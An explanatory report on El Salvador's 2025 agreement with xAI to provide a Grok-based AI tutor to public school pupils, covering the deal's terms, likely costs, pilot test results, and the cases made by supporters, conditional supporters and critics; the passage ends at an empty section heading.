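# El Salvador's agreement with xAI to give public school pupils a Grok-based AI tutor

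## What was announced in December 2025, and who is involved

On 11 December 2025, the government of El Salvador and xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, announced a partnership to give public school pupils an AI tutor based on xAI's chatbot, Grok. xAI (2025) planned to reach more than 5,000 schools and more than one million pupils within two years, and called the project the world's first nationwide AI education programme. In the same statement, President Nayib Bukele described El Salvador as "a testbed for innovation", and Musk spoke of bringing Grok "to every student" in the country.

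Other governments were making similar but smaller deals at the time. Singer (2026), who covers technology for the *New York Times*, listed Microsoft's promise of AI tools and training for more than 200,000 students and educators in the United Arab Emirates, and an agreement to provide ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's service for schools and universities, to 165,000 educators in Kazakhstan. Unlike the Kazakh agreement, which is for staff, El Salvador's is for children, and the two parties had yet to develop the tutor together when they announced it.

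El Salvador was already running a school modernisation programme that combines AI tutors with devices, internet connections, teaching materials, support for teachers and monitoring of results. It began with ten schools in 2024 and had reached about 1,000 by October 2026, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026). The programme is distinct from the December agreement, although public statements often treat them as one project. A pupil can have an AI tutor under the programme without ever using Grok, and good scores in the programme's schools are not by themselves evidence about Grok. Four things are in dispute: whether pupils are using Grok at all, whether the programme improves learning, whether Grok is safe for children, and who controls the tutor and the pupils' data.

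### Grok and its owner

Grok is a family of large language models and also the chatbot that runs on them. A large language model is a program that a company trains on very large amounts of text to predict the next fragment of a passage. With each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the right continuation more likely. Further training, on examples of good answers and on ratings of its replies, enables the program to hold a conversation. It can then reply fluently to almost anything a user types or says, but it has no built-in list of checked facts. A wrong reply can therefore read as smoothly as a right one, and the same question can get different answers on different days.

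People can use Grok inside X, Musk's social network, or in a separate app. Both X and Grok now belong to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which announced in early February 2026 that it was acquiring xAI (Tamsut, 2026, *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*). Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cites people familiar with the deal who put xAI's share of that value at 250 billion dollars. xAI was renamed SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*), straight after SpaceX's stock-market flotation (Walla, 2026, *אילון מאסק מאחד כוחות*). El Salvador's partner, called xAI in the December statement, was a private AI company at the time and is now part of a listed space company.

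### What an AI tutor does

An AI tutor is software that uses a language model to teach one pupil at a time by explaining, asking questions and setting exercises. To see how this differs from a general chatbot, suppose a pupil has to add 1/2 and 1/3 and types 2/5. The chatbot will usually reply with the answer, 5/6, and a few lines of working, which the pupil can copy.

The tutor first has to work out how the pupil got 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3. Here the pupil added the top numbers (1 + 1) and then the bottom numbers (2 + 3), which is a misunderstanding of what a fraction is and needs a different remedy from an arithmetic slip. As a hint, the tutor might ask whether 2/5 is more or less than a half. It is less, which can't be right because the pupil started with a half and added to it. If the pupil is still stuck, the tutor can suggest converting both fractions to sixths. Once the pupil gets to 3/6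 + 2/6 = 5/6, the tutor sets 1/4 + 1/3 to check whether the pupil has learned the method, and goes back to equivalent fractions if not.

An AI tutor and the ordinary Grok app can use the same language model. The tutor adds instructions not to hand over the answer, a curriculum to follow, a record of what the pupil has mastered, and usually a way for the teacher to see that record. xAI promised roughly this, describing "curriculum-aligned tutoring" that adjusts to each pupil's pace, preferences and level. The ordinary app would provide very little of it. Any step of the tutoring can also fail. If the model misreads a mistake, it will give a hint for a problem the pupil doesn't have, and a ten-year-old would find that hard to notice.

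### The school system

The project as announced would cover nearly the whole public school system. *Plan Estratégico Institucional 2025-2029* (2025), the five-year plan of the education ministry (MINED), counts 5,161 public schools in 2023, with about 1.127 million pupils and 49,000 teachers. (An earlier official count for the same year, reported in El Salvador Now's *School Enrollment in El Salvador Grew by Only 0.7% in 2023* (2024), had 1,108,401 pupils in public schools.) A project that reaches more than 5,000 schools can therefore leave out no more than about 160, and it must include very small rural schools.

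| Public schools, 2023 | Rural | Urban |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | 3,888 | 1,273 |
| Pupils | 564,581 | 562,183 |
| Pupils per school, average | 145 | 442 |
| Pupils per school, median | 84 | 297 |
| Teachers | 24,248 | 24,750 |
| Teachers per school, average | 6.2 | 19.4 |

Three quarters of the public schools are rural, but they teach only half the pupils. A thousand average urban schools would hold about 39% of all public pupils, compared with about 13% for a thousand average rural ones, so the number of schools a programme has reached is a poor guide to the number of children it has reached.

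Most children start school, but many do not finish. MINED puts net attendance at 96.4% in primary school, but in upper secondary it falls to 61.4% in towns and 42.4% in the countryside. In 2023 the secondary completion rate was 43.2%, against an average of 71.5% for Latin America. The average Salvadoran completes 7.4 years of education (Galdamez, 2025, *El Salvador’s Education Ministry Confirms AI Integration*). A tutor could not address some of the causes. Nearly half of boys aged 15 to 18 who had left school said they left because they needed to work. Girls of that age most often named lack of interest, followed by housework and caring for relatives.

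Schools are short of staff, especially outside the towns. A school with six teachers often has to teach several grades in one room. Public schools have on average 0.5 posts for support staff such as counsellors, and rural schools have 0.3. Teachers' unions say the government has made matters worse. In El Diario de Hoy (2025), Idalia Zúniga of the Frente Magisterial Salvadoreño, a teachers' organisation, blamed budget cuts for school closures and mergers, and called on the government to reopen schools and hire more teachers. The same article cited finance ministry records showing that the number of teachers had fallen.

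The government began handing out laptops to public school pupils in 2021. Its device programme, *Enlaces con la Educación* ("Links with Education"), provides computers and tablets to pupils and teachers from early childhood to secondary school, and Galdamez reported that it runs on Google platforms under an agreement with the government. An AI tutor that runs on a company's servers needs a working device and a usable school connection, and handing out laptops doesn't ensure that they still work three years later or that the school has such a connection. MINED acknowledges a shortage of school buildings and problems with basic services, which are worst in rural schools.

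Two foreign lenders are helping to pay for the wider school reform, though neither is a party to the December agreement. In March 2026 the World Bank (2026) approved a loan of 501 million dollars for AprendES, a programme of learning and school technology for grades 2 to 11. The loan supports a government programme that runs until 2031, and the bank pays out the money as the country makes progress on learning, effective use of technology and the strength of its institutions. The loan's aims include connectivity and working devices, which suggests that many schools still lacked them three months after the xAI announcement. CAF, a Latin American development bank, is lending up to 100 million dollars, which is meant to benefit more than 100,000 pupils and 2,000 teachers. Dinero's *Funding advances to modernize school infrastructure and technology* lists tablets, computers and AI tools for teachers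 among the planned purchases.

### Bukele, Trigueros and the plans before the deal

Bukele has been president since 2019. Many people praise his campaign against the gangs, while others accuse him of rights violations. His school reform stresses discipline and courtesy and bans "inclusive language", according to the news report *El Salvador to use Elon Musk’s Grok in public education*. He has announced large technology projects before. In 2021 El Salvador became the first country to make bitcoin legal tender. In November 2025, a month before the xAI deal, Bukele announced a partnership with Google on a mobile app for free online medical consultations, in which AI assists the doctors. Associated Press' *El Salvador teams up with Elon Musk's xAI* (2025) presents the school project, like these two, as a large bet on technology.

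The education ministry had its own AI plan before xAI's involvement became public. In mid-November 2025, Karla Trigueros, the education minister, presented her 2026 budget to the Legislative Assembly's finance committee and said that AI would enter public classrooms the following year. She described this as part of *Mi Nueva Escuela* ("My New School"), the reform that Bukele proposed in 2022. Galdamez reported that the budget set aside 301.1 million dollars for reform projects, including 200 million from foreign loans. The money was to cover connections, equipment and new digital platforms. Trigueros also promised training for 46,000 teachers and six million new textbooks.

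She described the AI tools as support for teachers and gave no details of how schools would use them. Google is the only technology supplier mentioned in Galdamez's account. Four weeks later, the government presented xAI as its partner for the entire public system. Talks with xAI may already have been far along when Trigueros spoke, but it is equally possible that the ministry's plan and the president's deal developed separately. The ministry meant to bring AI into schools in 2026 with or without Grok, so the presence of AI tutors in classrooms that year would not by itself show that xAI had delivered.

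### PISA, PISA for Schools and selection effects

Arguments about whether any of this works rely heavily on two tests with similar names. One is PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds in mathematics, reading and science. The OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries, runs PISA and counted more than 760,000 participants from 91 countries and economies in 2025. Arias Ortiz, Giambruno and colleagues explain in *PISA en América Latina y el Caribe 2025* that each country tests a sample of pupils representing all its 15-year-olds in school from seventh grade up. This excludes teenagers who have dropped out, a large group in El Salvador.

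El Salvador has taken part in PISA twice. In 2022 it came 78th of 81, according to El Salvador Now's *El Salvador in the last places of the new PISA report* (2023). El Salvador in English's *El Salvador’s Ministry of Education Presents PISA 2025 Results* (2026) reports that in 2025 it gained 12 points in science, three in mathematics and two in reading. The OECD lists El Salvador among the countries that improved because of its science gain, but the gains in mathematics and reading are so small that they could be due to sampling chance. None of the three gains can be due to the December agreement, because pupils sat the test before xAI had begun its two-year rollout.

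PISA for Schools is a separate test that measures the same skills as PISA and reports them on the same scale. A school can therefore compare itself with whole countries, but the results describe only the schools that take the test. The OECD's *PISA for Schools* page describes it as a diagnostic tool for school improvement, rules out using it for league tables or marketing, and normally requires at least 42 tested pupils before a school gets its own report. El Salvador's education ministry is itself the accredited test provider. It used the test in the pilot, which covered the first 171 public schools where it tested the results of the modernisation programme.

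The pilot schools' results may reflect a selection effect, a difference that comes from who was chosen or who volunteered and would exist without any intervention. Bukele has said that the government picked the schools for connectivity, infrastructure, teacher readiness and willingness to take on the new model, not for their marks (El Salvador in English, *Nayib Bukele*, 2026). Schools with good internet, sound buildings and keen teachers may well have scored above the national average before the tutor arrived. Measuring how much the programme added would require their earlier scores, or the scores of similar schools that went without it.

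## What the published terms say and leave out

The public record of the December agreement consists of two announcements: a statement on xAI's website and a longer joint release, which Dinero published in Spanish and the website AI Spectrum India in English. Neither is a contract. Together they contain three promises that an outsider could check and several more that nobody could check, because the wording sets no standard.

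| Clause | Kind | Missing detail |
|---|---|---|
| Grok in more than 5,000 public schools | Measurable | When a school counts as having Grok |
| More than one million pupils | Measurable | How much use counts |
| Over two years | Measurable | Interim targets |
| Curriculum-aligned tutoring | Intent | Grades, subjects, who checks |
| Teachers as partners | Intent | Training, control over the tutor |
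| Joint development | Intent | Division of work, ownership |
| New datasets | Intent | Contents, permitted uses |
| Governance, auditing and safety frameworks | Intent | Start date, auditor |
| El Salvador as a "testbed" | Description | Design of the test, publication of results |

### The measurable promises

The school and pupil numbers depend on what it means to "deploy" Grok. A school might count once someone has created accounts for it, or only once its pupils use the tutor every week. If a million pupils each logged in once, xAI could say that it had kept its promise. The published terms also include no interim targets, so a first year with no pupils using Grok would not have broken them.

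The joint release goes slightly further on schools, since it covers all of them, but it doesn't give a number of pupils. It promises tutoring for "every Salvadoran student", which taken literally would include those in private schools, though the rest of the release is about public ones. Neither text sets a target for learning. The joint release mentions "measurable, system-wide digital transformation" but doesn't specify a measure.

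xAI's two-year deadline, counted from the announcement, is 11 December 2027. Bukele has since given a later date for the modernisation programme. On 5 September 2026 he wrote that it would be in all public schools "in 18 months", or about March 2028, in a message reposted on the forum Free Republic (SmokingJoe, 2026, *The participating students achieved results comparable to the averages in Sweden*). This doesn't formally move xAI's deadline. But if AI tutors of any kind reach the last schools only in March 2028, xAI can meet its deadline only if nearly all schools get Grok in the first 15 of those 18 months.

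### The statements of intent

Curriculum-aligned tutoring is the closest thing to a product specification in either announcement. Dinero's Spanish version says the tutor follows the national curriculum, while the English versions don't specify which curriculum. Neither announcement lists grades or subjects. LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Partners With El Salvador* reported that Bukele's announcement covered first grade through high school. Digital Watch's *El Salvador partners with xAI on nationwide AI education plan* listed mathematics, science and English, help for teachers with lesson planning and grading, and possible offline use. Neither announcement includes these details, so it is unclear whether they bind xAI.

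xAI describes teachers as "collaborative partners", and the joint release has "highly motivated partners". This at least suggests that the two parties don't intend to replace them. A partner normally has some say, though, and neither text covers whether teachers can read what a pupil typed, correct the tutor or switch it off. Neither mentions training. The promise to involve "thousands of teachers" would hold if 3,000 of the 49,000 in public schools took part.

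According to the joint release, El Salvador will go from "technology adopter to technology architect", but neither text specifies who will own what the two parties develop together, who will write the software or who will pay for the work. If the government owned the tutor's instructions, its exercises and the records of pupils' progress, it could replace Grok with another company's model and keep the rest, whereas it would have to start again if xAI owned all of that. Neither text mentions the education ministry, although the ministry would presumably have to supply the curriculum and the teachers' time.

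The two parties also plan to produce datasets, which the joint release presents as a guide for AI in education worldwide. In AI, a dataset is usually a collection of examples for training or testing a model. Here it could be a bank of exercises written by Salvadoran teachers, which would raise few objections, or millions of conversations between children and Grok. Dinero's text has "bases de datos" (databases), which is no clearer. Neither announcement covers whether xAI may train future models on pupils' conversations, which also depends on El Salvador's law on pupils' data.

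The joint release promises "governance, auditing, and safety frameworks." xAI's own statement is weaker. It mentions "frameworks" for responsible use and a general "focus on" safety, but not auditing. In both texts, the parties will create the frameworks during the project, with no commitment to finish them before the first pupil logs in. The government and xAI would also write the rules for auditing a system they had built together. That isn't necessarily a problem if an independent auditor does the auditing, but neither text provides for one. The joint release also promises "regulatory practices" for other countries to follow, which would give xAI, as a supplier, a part in drafting rules for its own market.

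The joint release also describes Grok as a "maximally truth-seeking AI companion", which is marketing. A testable version would set a maximum rate of wrong answers on, for example, the sixth-grade mathematics curriculum.

Bukele's word "testbed" ("laboratorio de innovación" in Dinero's version) creates no obligation. The announcements do not include a comparison group, a way for parents to refuse, a rule for stopping if something goes wrong, or publication of results, all of which a proper test would need.

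### The terms that are not public

The Tico Times' *Bukele and Elon Musk Bring Grok AI to El Salvador Public Schools* (2025) noted on the day of the announcement that xAI had not explained the technical details. Neither announcement includes:

- the contract, or how long it runs (two years is the period for the rollout, which may not be the length of the agreement);
- the price, and who pays it;
- the version of Grok;
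- a minimum age (starting in first grade would include children of about seven);
- the languages, though Spanish is the obvious assumption;
- the devices, which the government is financing partly through separate loans;
- service levels, such as how quickly xAI must fix an outage during school hours;
- liability if the tutor harms a pupil or leaks personal data;
- exit terms, including what happens to the software and the records if either side withdraws;
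- the name of an auditor.

The exit terms have become more important since December because xAI now belongs to SpaceX. A contract would normally settle whether a new owner has to honour xAI's promise.

The missing version number also leaves it unclear whether the tutor's model will change over time. In xAI's developer documentation (2026), a plain model name points to the latest stable version, while a name with a date stays fixed on one release. xAI recommends plain names for most users. If the schools' tutor uses a plain name, its model could change from one week to the next, and a safety check from March might not apply to the model pupils use in August. New versions come quickly. Grok 4.6 was xAI's flagship on 21 August 2026, and Grok 4.7 was on the price list by 10 October.

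There is no public sign that the government has released the contract or formally classified it, though a classification could have gone unreported. An earlier case suggests that requesting the contract may not be enough to obtain it. In August 2023 Bukele announced on X that he had signed an agreement with Google Cloud, and someone requested a copy under the access-to-information law. The responsible unit answered that it did not have one. In its ruling, the president's office (Presidencia de la República, 2023) declared the document "inexistente" (non-existent) on the grounds that the matter fell outside the unit's functions. Another agency may well hold the agreement, so the ruling isn't evidence that nobody signed one. The same ruling quotes guidance that an authority must show it has searched exhaustively before declaring a document non-existent.

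A newer law could make it harder to compare prices. In September 2026 the Legislative Assembly approved special rules for national AI projects (Alegria, 2026, *Proyectos de IA tendrán contratación directa en El Salvador*). Under certain conditions, the state can contract directly with a supplier, without a competitive tender. The national AI agency, ANIA, decides which projects qualify and can include ones already under way. It is unclear whether ANIA has given the Grok tutor this status. If it has, there might never be a rival bid to compare with xAI's terms.

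### Is Grok free?

The claim that El Salvador gets Grok free comes from Jen Kha, managing partner and head of global partnerships at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas* (Martínez, 2026) quotes a transcript of an interview in which Kha named El Salvador among the countries adopting AI fastest and said it had put Grok in its schools "gratis". Musk shared a post about the interview with the comment "Grok providing schooling in El Salvador". On 30 August 2026 Bukele replied that there would be "great news on this in a week".

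Support for this claim is thin, because Kha does not speak for either party and neither Musk's comment nor Bukele's reply mentions price. The news that followed on 5 September was about the pilot's test results. El Salvador in English's *Elon Musk Highlights El Salvador’s Free Grok Access for Schools* (2026) repeats the claim, but its only source is Kha. Kha's firm is also not a detached observer of Musk's company. Two weeks earlier, its partners Wang, Bornstein and Casado had published *Cursor + SpaceXAI* (2026), subtitled "the fastest iterating team wins".

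It is also unclear what "free" means here. Pupils presumably don't pay for a tutor in a public school, whether or not the government does. Neither announcement mentions a price, so xAI may have waived its fee permanently, it may intend to charge after the two-year rollout, or the government may already be paying. The ministry's 2026 budget includes money for new digital platforms, which could cover a payment to xAI. It is plausible that xAI is charging nothing, given what it stands to gain, but nobody in a position to know has publicly confirmed it.

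### What free supply would be worth

xAI's public prices allow a rough estimate. The company charges developers by the token, a fragment of text that is usually shorter than a word. xAI's *Key Information*, its price list of 10 October 2026, has separate rates for input (what the model reads) and output (what it writes). The input for each reply includes the earlier conversation, so a tutor reads far more than a pupil types. Some models also write out reasoning before they answer, and xAI bills for that text too.

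The estimate below assumes one million pupils and a school year of 40 weeks. In the low case, each pupil spends half an hour a week with Grok 4.3, a cheap model, and gets one reply a minute. For each reply, the model reads 1,000 tokens and writes 100, which is a short paragraph. Developers can switch off the model's reasoning, according to xAI's *Grok 4.3*. In the high case, each pupil spends two hours a week with Grok 4.7 and gets two replies a minute. For each reply, the model reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500, most of them reasoning. The minutes and tokens are assumptions, not figures from Salvadoran classrooms.

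| Estimate | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per pupil per week | 30 | 120 |
| Input tokens per minute | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Output tokens per minute | 100 | 1,000 |
| Price per million input tokens | $1.25 | $2.00 |
| Price per million output tokens | $2.50 | $6.00 |
| Cost per minute | $0.0015 | $0.014 |
| Cost per pupil per year | $1.80 | $67.20 |
| Cost for one million pupils per year | $1.8 million | $67.2 million |

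In the low case, a minute costs 1,000 × $1.25 / 1,000,000 for input plus 100 × $2.50 / 1,000,000 for output, or $0.0015. Each pupil uses 30 × 40 = 1,200 minutes a year, so the annual cost per pupil is $1.80. The high case is about 37 times as expensive, because pupils use the tutor for four times as long and each minute costs about nine times as much.

The cost may depend more on whether the tutor talks than on how long pupils use it. Children who are still learning to read can't do much with a typed tutor, and xAI charges $0.08 a minute for live spoken conversation. At that rate, half an hour a week for a million pupils would cost $96 million a year, which is more than two hours of typing a week would cost in the high case.

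These are list prices, and a government would expect a discount on a million users. xAI's discount for input that the model has already processed would also lower both totals. xAI doesn't publish its own cost of running the service, which is presumably lower still. But the estimate leaves out the cost of building the tutor, training teachers, technical support, devices and internet connections. The totals are for a full rollout, so a year with fewer pupils would cost proportionally less. The low case would be 0.6% of the education ministry's reform budget for 2026, and the high case about 22%.

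### What each side gains if no money changes hands

If the cost is near the low case, giving Grok away would be cheap marketing. xAI was trying to sell to governments well before the December agreement. Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, reported that in July 2025 xAI had launched a unit for US government business and signed a Pentagon contract worth up to 200 million dollars. A company selling to ministries needs a reference customer, an existing client it can point to, and a whole national school system would be an unusually good one. The joint release openly states that the project is meant to establish xAI's ability to support other countries, and xAI's own statement ends with an email address for interested governments.

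xAI would also have welcomed the favorable publicity from a project to teach a million children. Mathews noted that the company had most recently been in the news that July because its chatbot praised Hitler.

Usage data could be worth more than either. Logs of tutoring sessions record the mistakes children make, the hints they get and whether their next answer is right. If the agreement lets xAI keep and reuse these logs, the company could use them to improve a tutor that it then sells elsewhere. Collecting them on this scale would be hard without a government's help.

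The government would get technology it could not easily build itself and the international attention it has been seeking. Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (2026) quotes Stacy Herbert, director of the National Bitcoin Office, who called the country "the World's AI Sandbox" while promoting an AI conference there in April 2026. In the same article, however, Rafael Aguirre, of a union of social security doctors, complains that the government's telemedicine app has made El Salvador a "testing lab" again, as bitcoin did.

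A free service would also leave the government with less leverage, because it would have no payment to withhold if the tutor performed badly. If xAI began to charge once 5,000 schools had built their lessons around Grok, the government would have to pay, find another supplier or take the tutor away from pupils who were used to it.

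## The case for the project, the case for conditions, and the case against

People who agree about the published terms can still disagree about whether the project is a good idea. Bukele, Musk and xAI want AI tutors in every public school as soon as possible. The World Bank and some researchers want them too, but as one part of a larger reform with measured results. The critics include teachers' organisations that put staff and buildings first, and writers who distrust the companies involved. Some of their objections apply to any AI tutor, others only to Grok. Much of the argument since September 2026 has been about the modernisation programme, and points for or against that programme don't necessarily apply to the December agreement.

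### Supporters: individual teaching for everyone

No supporter has set out the whole argument in one place, but their statements fit together as four premises:

1. Good teachers are scarce, and the children who most need them are the least likely to have one.
2. Children learn more when someone teaches them individually, but no government can afford that with human teachers.
3. Software can teach pupils individually in every school at once, at a small cost per pupil.
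4. A small country can do this before richer ones, and gains by going first.

On the first premise, xAI promises "world-class education" for "every child, from urban centers to rural communities". The joint release, published in Dinero's *El Salvador y xAI lanzan el primer modelo educativo del mundo*, extends this promise to children of any social background. According to El Salvador INFO's *El Salvador’s Education Ministry Confirms AI Integration as Core*, AI tools can offer steady support in schools that lack resources and can help teachers whose pupils are at very different levels. The second use would matter most in small rural schools, because a teacher with three grades in one room can teach only one at a time, and the other two could work with the tutor in the meantime.

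Some arithmetic supports the second and third premises. Giving a million pupils half an hour a week with a human tutor would take 500,000 hours a week. If each tutor worked 25 hours a week, the country would need 20,000 of them, about 41% of the number of teachers now in public schools. The same half-hour of typed conversation with Grok would cost about $1.8 million a year in the low case estimated above, enough to pay each of those human tutors $90 a year. Grok's cost advantage is much smaller if it has to speak, as it would with children who can't yet read well. At xAI's list price for spoken conversation, the tutoring would cost $96 million a year, enough to pay each human tutor $4,800, which is closer to a real wage.

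Bukele's version of the fourth premise is that countries can "leapfrog directly to the top through bold policy and strategic vision". He compares the project to his security policy, which he considers a global standard. In the interview that Martínez reported, Jen Kha, the investor who said that El Salvador had Grok for free, named South Korea and El Salvador as countries that are adopting AI quickly. She also said that some countries are moving faster than the United States.

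Bukele has also answered people who fear the technology itself. On the day of the announcement, he posted that AI is "neither salvation nor doom in itself; it is a mirror" (reproduced in the blog entry *grok tutoring*, 2025). In his view, AI reflects the intentions of whoever uses it, so a government with good intentions has little reason to avoid using it. A critic could accept the premise and draw the opposite conclusion, because the outcome would then depend on the intentions of Bukele and Musk.

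Since September, supporters have also been able to cite test scores. Bukele compared the pilot schools' results with the Swedish and German averages, according to Diario La Página's *Presidente Bukele resalta exitoso plan piloto educativo basado en IA* (2026).

On 30 October 2026 Peru's president, Keiko Fujimori, visited a renovated school in Santa Tecla with El Salvador's education minister, Karla Trigueros. *Keiko Fujimori busca llevar a Perú tutorías con IA de El Salvador* (Hernandez, 2026) reports that Fujimori mentioned the PISA tests when praising AI tutoring, and said her delegation was taking home "this fabulous idea". Peru plans to build 500 schools in 2027 and connect them by satellite internet, but neither government confirmed an agreement or a date for AI tutoring there.

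Fujimori's interest shows that the idea appeals to other politicians, as xAI hoped, but it is not further evidence that tutoring works. In the remarks Hernandez quotes, Fujimori did not name a supplier, and she described the AI as something used in addition to teachers, with a daily check on pupils' progress. That description is closer to the World Bank's position than to Musk's talk of putting AI "directly in the hands of an entire generation".

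The first premise is hard to dispute, given how few teachers the rural schools have. The second is plausible for human tutors, but the argument needs it to hold for software too. Besides explaining, a human tutor notices when a child has stopped trying, and the child may work harder because the tutor is there. Only trials can show how much of the benefit remains without a human tutor. The third premise is in tension with the first, because the rural schools with the worst teacher shortages also have the worst basic services and will probably be the hardest to equip.

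Bitcoin is a discouraging precedent for going first. A Central American University survey cited in *El Salvador to use Elon Musk’s Grok in public education* found that about 92% of Salvadorans were not using bitcoin in 2024, three years after it became legal tender. Global Voices reported that the Legislative Assembly made its use voluntary in 2025, under pressure from the International Monetary Fund. The comparison is imperfect, because a pupil whose teacher sets work on Grok can't ignore it as easily as a shopkeeper can ignore a bitcoin app. But it does show that a country can be the first to adopt a technology without getting its people to use it.

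### Conditional supporters: one part of a larger reform

The World Bank, which is lending El Salvador money for the wider reform, welcomed the pilot's results more cautiously than Bukele did. According to Periódico Equilibrium's *Banco Mundial reconoce avances en la educación en El Salvador* (2026), it called them surprising and very encouraging but said they do not yet describe the whole school system. The bank believes large improvements are possible even in the short term, given good technical work and "rigorous implementation".

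Supporters of this position argue that the tutor has to be part of structured teaching, in which the teacher, the textbook and the software follow the same sequence and regular tests show who has fallen behind. Teachers need training to work this way. Twenty exercises on fractions do a pupil little good if the teacher is on a different topic that week, or never finds out that the pupil got fifteen of them wrong. Nobody can know in advance whether a given combination will work in Salvadoran classrooms, so the government should measure the results before expanding the programme, and change it if the results are poor.

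The plans for the modernisation programme include most of these parts. El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026) lists teacher training, support for school administrators, teaching materials, monitoring, evaluation and connectivity alongside the tutors. According to Estrategia & Negocios, the World Bank-backed reform should benefit about 500,000 pupils, half the number in the December announcement. Neither announcement of the December agreement mentions teacher training or measured learning, so someone who holds the World Bank's view could support the programme and still be unconvinced by the deal with xAI.

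Teachers' unions outside El Salvador hold a similar view. Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, wants AI to protect equity and quality, and to support teachers in their essential role without replacing them. xAI, which calls teachers partners, accepts this in principle, and the disagreement is over whether anyone will check that it happens in practice.

María Elena Enríquez, a master's student in strategic communication at the Universidad Centroamericana José Simeón Cañas, makes the fullest Salvadoran case for conditions. In *La IA en la educación salvadoreña* (2026), she examines how the government talks about AI in schools. She finds "strategic silences", subjects that officials leave out or play down although the public needs them to judge the policy. Officials stress innovation and global competitiveness, but say much less about personal data, reliance on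 private platforms, teacher training and how the results will be evaluated. They also give little prominence to the views of teachers, pupils and parents.

Enríquez gives two reasons why the silences matter. First, if the government raises expectations that schools can't meet, people may lose faith in the reform and in the institutions behind it. Second, talk about preparing children for the future can draw attention away from problems such as weak reading and dropping out. She also warns that technology tends to reproduce or widen the gaps between schools when nobody deals with what causes them. She still thinks AI could improve schools if it comes with careful planning, constant teacher training and systematic evaluation.

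Her essay is about communication and does not try to measure what pupils learned. She also allows that the silences may not be deliberate. The journal accepted the essay in May 2026, before the pilot schools took their test. With that test, the government has partly answered her complaint about evaluation, but it has not answered her other complaints.

The World Bank is lending money for the reform and wants it to succeed, so its caveat is more credible than its praise.

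A more general weakness of the conditional position is that it is hard to disprove. If a programme fails, its defenders can always say that the training was too short or the implementation not rigorous enough. The conditions would mean little unless they specified how many days of training are required, how large the gain in learning must be, and who can halt the expansion if schools fall short. The World Bank has published a readiness checklist for AI in education, but it has little force if a president has already promised to reach every school by a certain date. The programme was in more than 1,000 schools by the time Bukele publicised the results from the first 171, so the expansion went ahead before outsiders had examined them.

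The government chose the pilot schools for their connectivity, infrastructure and teacher readiness, so they already met many of the conditions. The remaining schools mostly meet fewer of them. If the conditions matter as much as the World Bank thinks, the benefit per pupil should shrink as the programme spreads, unless the government improves those schools first. The supporters' argument does not predict this decline.

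### Objections to any AI tutor

Salvadoran critics mainly argue that the project gets priorities wrong. They say public schools fail poor children because they lack teachers and decent buildings, and because many families can't afford to keep a child in class. In their view, an AI tutor addresses none of these problems and takes money and attention from measures that would. They therefore expect it to help least in the schools with the biggest problems, while giving the government something impressive to announce.

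Paz Zetino of Bases Magisteriales, a teachers' organisation, said in October 2026 that "technology, by itself, is not solving the educational problems". According to Zetino's figures, reported in Diario Co Latino's *Bases Magisteriales* (2026), the government had handed over only 140 of the 1,004 schools where rebuilding had begun, or about 14%. A lack of money does not fully explain this, since the education ministry had planned to spend $140 million on remodelling schools in 2026, financed by a loan from a regional development bank. Zetino was also sceptical about the government's announcement that it would double education spending as a share of national income.

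In September 2026 the ministry invited Salvadoran and foreign professionals to apply as in-person tutors. Diario Co Latino's *DESPIDIERON A MILES DE MAESTROS EXPERIMENTADOS, AHORA EL MINED BUSCA A TUTORES* (2026) called this a deep contradiction because, by the newspaper's account, the ministry had earlier dismissed thousands of experienced teachers. The recruitment counts against the fear that the government wants to replace people with software, but it also suggests that the ministry doubts software is enough.

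In Diario Co Latino's *Economía e IA* (2026), the columnist Leonel Herrera accuses Bukele of celebrating AI tutors, which are "not a priority for the people", while keeping quiet about the cost of living. He cites a consumer foundation's finding that 41.7% of Salvadorans have trouble feeding themselves for lack of money. This is a reasonable objection to an expensive programme. It is a weaker objection to Grok itself if xAI really is supplying it free, though the country still has to repay the loans for devices and connections. Hunger also matters for learning, because a child who comes to class without breakfast will get less out of any tutor.

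Teachers' leaders also complain that they are not consulted. In November 2025, a few weeks before the xAI announcement, the ministry was planning to change the curriculum. El Salvador Now's *Educators unions await details on curriculum overhaul* (2025) reports that David Rodríguez of Bases Magisteriales described this as a top-down decision with no significant information. Israel Montano of ANDES 21 de Junio, another teachers' association, agreed, and Francisco Zelada of the union SIMEDUCO said that they did not know which way the changes would go. None of the three was talking about Grok, but a tutor that follows the national curriculum depends on teachers who know that curriculum, and their leaders did not know how it would change.

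None of these teachers' leaders rejects AI tutors outright. Zetino's words "by itself" make the statement conditional, and the World Bank could agree with it. The two sides differ mostly over whether to trust the government to provide the training, buildings and staff that a tutor needs. The World Bank expects it to, but the teachers' organisations, whose members work in the schools, do not.

Enríquez bases an objection on Sweden's experience. Sweden promoted digital tools in schools for more than a decade, then reconsidered after official evaluations and academic debate pointed to weaker reading comprehension. News reports later described a return to textbooks, paper and pencil. Enríquez made this comparison several months before Bukele chose Sweden as one of the two countries to measure the pilot schools against. Sweden's experience gives reason for caution about heavy screen use, but it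 is weak evidence about AI tutors, which give feedback that a digital textbook can't. Other changes in Swedish schools or homes may also have contributed to the decline in reading.

Another objection is that the project makes El Salvador dependent on technology companies. In the subtitle of *El Salvador*, an essay for the Latin American news site NODAL, Jouli (2026) places the country's digital education "under the rules of" a new financial and technological aristocracy. Public evidence for this objection predates the xAI agreement. Global Voices reported that Google, after its 2023 agreement with the government, opened an office in the country in 2024 to help digitise public services. The xAI agreement gives a second American company a role in a basic public service, and a small country has little influence over companies of this size. The objection would apply equally to a tutor from Google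 or OpenAI, and would be much weaker if El Salvador owned the lesson materials and the pupils' records.

### Objections to Grok in particular

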